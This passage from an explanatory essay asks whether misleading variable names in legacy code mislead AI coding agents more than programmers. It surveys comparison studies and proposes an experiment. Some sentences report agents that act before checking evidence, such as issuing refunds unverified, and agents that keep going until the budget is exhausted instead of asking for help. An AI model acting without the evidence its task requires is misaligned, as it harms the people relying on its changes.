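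Because of the limit of 500, a member who orders goods for 499 pays 449.10, while one who orders goods for 500 pays the full 500. Perhaps the shop negotiates separate prices for large orders, or perhaps the discount was meant to reward large orders and a programmer typed `<` instead of `>` years ago. The code and the parity test can't show whether the shop wants this limit. Keeping the limit in the translation was still right, since the aim was to reproduce the old behaviour. But the manager may believe that all members get the discount and expect the change to apply to an order of 600.

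Ferenczi and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their paper on the Locksmith Loop, writing that "parity preserves bugs". They consider this desirable in a direct translation, because any change in behaviour would look like a new fault to the program's maintainers. They say that checking whether the program is correct requires a specification from outside it.

Companies want agents to do both kinds of work. Cognition (2026) reports that clients have used its own agent, Devin, to move a customs process out of COBOL and to revise how hundreds of programs handle tax numbers. In the first job, the new program can be compared with the old one throughout. The second is more like the year-2000 repairs, because somebody has to find every field that holds a tax number before changing anything. Cognition notes that a tax number is much easier to trace in a modern program than in COBOL, because a modern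 program can keep it in a single variable with a descriptive name.

Agents also lose a useful source of feedback when they have nothing to compare a program's behaviour with. *Legacy-Bench*, a benchmark of work on old code from the coding-agent company Factory, reports pass rates between 16.9% and 42.5% for 12 combinations of models and agents. They did best at fixing bugs in an old version of Java, where error messages show what went wrong and the agent can try again. During a translation, a parity test provides similar feedback even if the program never crashes. An agent that sets `discount_pct` to 15 gets no error message, and the program keeps charging 30 for an order of 200.

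The shop could reduce this risk by renaming `percent_charged` after the translation and before anybody asks for changes. The new program should still behave exactly like the old one then, so the parity test can confirm that the renaming broke nothing. A person who understands the calculation would have to check that the new name is accurate.

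## Whether models are more easily misled than people

Asking a person to check the names in a program makes the most sense if people are harder to mislead than models. Most experiments test only people or only models, but a few have given both the same code.

*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek et al., 2025) compared how poorly a model predicted the code at each point in a program with programmers' brain responses at the same point. The code contained "atoms of confusion", small patterns known to confuse programmers. For example, `int R = 3 + V1++;` uses the value of V1 and then adds one to it, while the clean version does this in two statements.

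The brain data came from an earlier experiment in which 24 programmers each read 72 pieces of Java code while wearing scalp electrodes, with an eye tracker recording where they looked. The researchers used 1,432 of the 1,728 readings. They measured a signal at the front of the head from 0.4 to 0.8 seconds after the reader's eyes landed on the pattern. The same signal appears when a sentence ends in an unexpected but plausible way.

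The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and the measure of its surprise was perplexity:

perplexity of a token = 1 / the probability the model gave that token

In one example, the highest perplexity was 1 in the clean version of the pattern and 555 in the confusing version, which means the model gave one token a chance of about 1 in 555. Perplexity correlated with the brain signal at 0.47 across the confusing snippets (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and at 0.05 across the clean ones, which could easily be chance. Abdelsalam and colleagues concluded that models and people are "similarly confused about the same code".

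### Shared confusion and shared mistakes

A model can have trouble with the same tasks as people and still be much less accurate. Le and colleagues compared seven small models with students who had predicted what the same functions return. Phi-4 Mini's difficulties matched the students' most closely, with a correlation of 0.47, but it was right only about 4% of the time, compared with about 37% for the students.

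A model can also assign a token a low probability and still work out what the code does. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) tested GPT-5.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3.5 on C++ code with and without atoms of confusion. Patterns like `V1++` didn't make any of the models worse at predicting the output, but unusual ways of writing numbers, such as `013` for 11, did. GPT-5.3 went from five correct answers out of five to two. With only five samples of each pattern, this pilot study can't give reliable error rates, but it does show why we shouldn't infer error rates from token probabilities.

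Confusing code is also different from misleading names. The Java snippets used names like V1 and R, which don't suggest a wrong meaning. A misleading name, on the other hand, needn't be surprising. TODAYS-365, for example, looks natural in an annual report, and only a reader who gets as far as the number 426 would be surprised. Abdelsalam and colleagues also built a tool that finds confusing code from peaks in perplexity, but it ignores peaks on identifiers. Many of those peaks come early in a program, where the model has too little context to predict the identifiers.

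### The same misnamed functions for students and models

The most direct comparison comes from *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), in which 50 computer science undergraduates predicted what 20 short functions return. Half the functions were in Python and half in JavaScript. The students had pencil and paper but couldn't run the code, and none of them saw the same function under two sets of names.

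The misleading names came from other programs, and the names within each function came from one subject area so that they seemed to belong together. For instance, a function called `fibfib`, which calculates a number sequence, became `smoothArea`, and its input `n` became `_lastNSecs`. Le and colleagues then gave the functions to their seven models. These are the percentages of right answers with original and misleading names, for the students and the two strongest models:

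| Reader | Both languages | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5 → 38.0 | 43 → 26 | 38 → 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | 63.8 → 51.8 | 58 → 38 | 70 → 65 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 → 34.2 | 40 → 26 | 50 → 42 |

Overall, the models lost 11 or 12 points and the students lost about 2. This is limited evidence that misleading names harm models more, because the students gave only 131 answers with the original names and 121 with the misleading ones. If we treat these answers as independent, the true change for students could be anything from a fall of about 15 points to a gain of about 10, a range that includes a fall as large as the models'.

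The average also combines very different results for JavaScript and Python. In JavaScript, the students lost about as much as the models. In Python, they did better with misleading names than with the original ones. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the original names encouraging wrong guesses, but it could also be chance.

Even the original versions lacked good function names. Every function was called `myFunct` except in the misleading version, so it is hard to tell how much the students would lose if a good name were replaced with a bad one.

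Even with misleading names, DeepSeek-R1 was right more often than the students were with the original names. A reader's accuracy can fall more than another's because of bad names and still be higher, so anyone choosing between a person and a model should compare their error rates with misleading names as well as their drops in accuracy.

Students with more than a year's experience in the language scored 40% with the original names and 56% with the misleading ones, and no model showed a similar improvement. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that mismatched names prompt experienced readers to check the code. However, the 56% seems to be based on only 27 answers.

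The students' timing fits this explanation better. When names were misleading, students who answered correctly typically took longer than those who answered incorrectly, while in most other versions the correct answers were faster. Students who answered quickly may have trusted the names.

### The case for special exposure

The argument that misleading names are a special problem for models has five premises:

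1. Models rely heavily on names.
2. The systems they work on often contain wrong names.
3. Models act before they consult the evidence that would correct them.
4. Nobody catches the mistake.
5. People in the same position would do better.

**Models rely heavily on names.** In the Face/Off tests, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at choosing between two descriptions fell from 99% to 76% when only the names were changed. But some models rely on names much more than others. When Spiess and colleagues gave 14 models functions with names that were unlikely to fit, accuracy fell by 4.3 points on average, and by only 2.8 without GPT-5.2.

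People rely on names too. In the study of nine developers, half of those who read `replaceChars` with its real names got it wrong. Shen and colleagues, who designed Face/Off, say they are not claiming a categorical difference between people and models.

**Software systems often contain wrong names.** Arnaoudova and colleagues' detector flagged thousands of mismatches in ten projects. Some evidence suggests that ordinary names could be better too. In *Understanding before Naming!* (2026), human raters preferred method names written by five models to the existing names in standard collections of code.

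One name can be worse than another without being false, and the search for bugs by Aghajani and colleagues suggests that many flagged mismatches are harmless. Shen and colleagues describe their misleading names as a stress test, not an estimate of how often such names occur. Wrong names also affect everyone who works on a system, so models would be more exposed to them than people only if models handled more of the badly named code. That is possible now that companies use agents to translate old programs.

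**Models act before they consult the evidence.** Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 656 cases in *From Evidence to Action*. In one example, an agent has to refund a duplicate charge and should first check that it is a duplicate. Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code, was right 97.7% of the time when it only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, but succeeded 60.3% of the time when it had to gather the evidence and take a single action itself. For GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, the rates were 96.5% and 52.7%. Agents that had obtained the required evidence usually carried out a single action correctly.

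These scores are strict because an agent fails if it issues the right refund without checking first. The cases weren't about misleading names, and no people attempted them for comparison.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models sometimes fail even after finding the evidence they need. The study gave eight models coding tasks with obstacles that many runs couldn't overcome without outside help. Nearly every run that needed help collected enough evidence to show this, but about a third carried on until they had used up their budget. Similarly, when Guzmán Lorenzo asked Opus 4.6 to restore code, it kept wrong names beside its own correct comments.

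So agents sometimes act too early and sometimes fail to use what they have found. An agent that acts too early might never see the 426 in Michael's report, while one that fails to use what it finds might see it and still write 365. Both problems have possible remedies. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent read and search freely but blocks its changes until the agent has the evidence they require. In Chen and colleagues' tests, giving agents a tool for requesting help cut the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%.

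People may be less able to catch mistakes in code they didn't write. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), participants looked for planted errors in three kinds of code. They spent an average of 2 minutes 3 seconds on code they had written themselves, 2 minutes 33 seconds on code they had produced with a model, and 4 minutes 8 seconds on unfamiliar code. They found the most errors in their own code and the fewest in the unfamiliar code. If agents write more of a system, fewer people may know it well enough to notice that a name is wrong.

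A model's confidence may not be much of a warning that it has been misled, either. Le and colleagues compared misleading names with uninformative ones on 50 tasks. When the models were wrong, misleading names made them more confident on 24 of the tasks and less confident on 26.

Automatic checks such as parity tests work the same way whether a person or a model made the mistake. People can also miss each other's mistakes, as Knight Capital's staff did when they overlooked the emails about Power Peg.

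The argument depends most on the premise that **people in the same position would do better**, because everything else in it could be true of people as well. The students' smaller overall loss is the best direct support, but it is too uncertain to be strong evidence, and the models in that study were far weaker than today's best. Programmers at Amazon and PayPal also misread curl's certificate option even though the manual explained it. The current evidence clearly shows that names can mislead models, but nobody has shown that the best agents are misled more often than programmers with the same information.

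### What each reader has to work with

People and agents often have different information. A programmer who has worked at a company for ten years may remember why "annual" means fourteen months, or know whom to ask. That knowledge probably matters more than any difference in how people and models read. But it doesn't help a new contractor, and it disappears when the people who remember leave. Familiarity can also make people stop noticing odd names. Arnaoudova and colleagues suspected this had happened to developers who judged their own projects.

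An agent can search for every use of a name, read the results and run the code within minutes. The same work could take a programmer an afternoon, and they might reasonably decide not to do it. In the SchrodingerRepo tests, agents made up for much of what they lost through renaming by exploring more. But searching every use of TODAYS-365 wouldn't explain why somebody chose 426 days, and if the only person who knows is a retired accountant, the agent needs a way to ask.

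Copies of one model can also make the same mistake in many places. Suppose three reviewers each have a 10% chance of misreading a name. If their mistakes are independent, all three will misread it one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they are copies of one model and always err together, they will all misread it one time in ten. The average number of mistakes per reviewer is the same, but the copies never disagree, so comparing their answers wouldn't reveal the mistake.

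Real copies fall between these extremes, because their answers vary and they may see different files. Opus 4.6 kept the same wrong names in every standard run of the restoration test, which suggests that copies can share many of their mistakes. People's mistakes aren't independent either, since the programmers at Amazon and PayPal misread curl's option in the same way.

A shared mistake can be easier to fix once somebody finds it. A company could add one instruction for all its agents and search their earlier work for the same error, whereas it might have to tell each of a hundred programmers separately. But until somebody finds the mistake, the agents could repeat it much faster than the programmers would.

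### An experiment that could settle it

A fair test would give programmers and current agents the same jobs in software that no model could have seen in training. Each job would depend on one name. Suppose a warehouse program stores a parcel's weight, including packaging, and a manager asks for shipping charges based on the total weight. The goods weigh 10 kg and the packaging 2 kg, so the field holds 12. The researchers would prepare three versions:

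| Version | Name of the field | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | `gross_weight` | Packaging is included |
| Uninformative | `fld_3` | Nothing |
| Misleading | `net_weight` | Packaging is not included |

`net_weight` already includes the packaging, so a reader who trusts the name will add the packaging again and charge for 14 kg instead of the correct 12. Any other number is a different kind of mistake. The project should contain enough evidence to find the right answer, such as the code that reads the scales. Readers should get no warning about names, and each should see only one version of each job.

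The test needs at least three groups: agents using several different models, experienced programmers new to the system, and programmers who have worked on it for a few weeks. The last group should learn the system with the test names in place, since they would notice if somebody renamed a familiar field. The programmers shouldn't use AI, or the experiment would partly compare agents with other agents.

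In half the jobs in each group, readers would be able to read only one file. In the other half, they could also search the whole project, run the code and question someone who knows its history. Agents and people should get the same answers to the same questions.

The main measure would be how much the misleading name increases the particular mistake it suggests:

name effect = mistake rate with the misleading name − rate of the same mistake with the uninformative name

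With invented results, the calculation might look like this:

| Group | Misleading name | Uninformative name | Name effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 30% | 5% | 25 points |
| New programmers | 20% | 8% | 12 points |

The names would then have misled agents more, by 13 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, the researchers would need about 230 answers for each of the four percentages. If each programmer did 12 jobs, four in each version, they would need about 58 new programmers for each level of access. The real number would be higher, because answers from the same person tend to be alike. The researchers should also use many different jobs, since running an agent a hundred times on one job mostly shows how it handles that job.

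The researchers should also record the overall error rate, the time and cost, and whether each reader looked at the decisive evidence before making a change. They could have a second reader review each change and measure how many mistakes still get through. They could also compare how often two copies of a model make the same mistake on a job with how often two programmers do.

If misleading names affected agents more than new programmers even with full access, that would be strong evidence that agents are especially easily misled. If the difference appeared only when agents could read just a single file, the obvious remedy would be to let them search and ask questions. If programmers who knew the system did better than agents but new programmers did not, the advantage would come from knowing the system, and companies could try to give agents that knowledge in writing.
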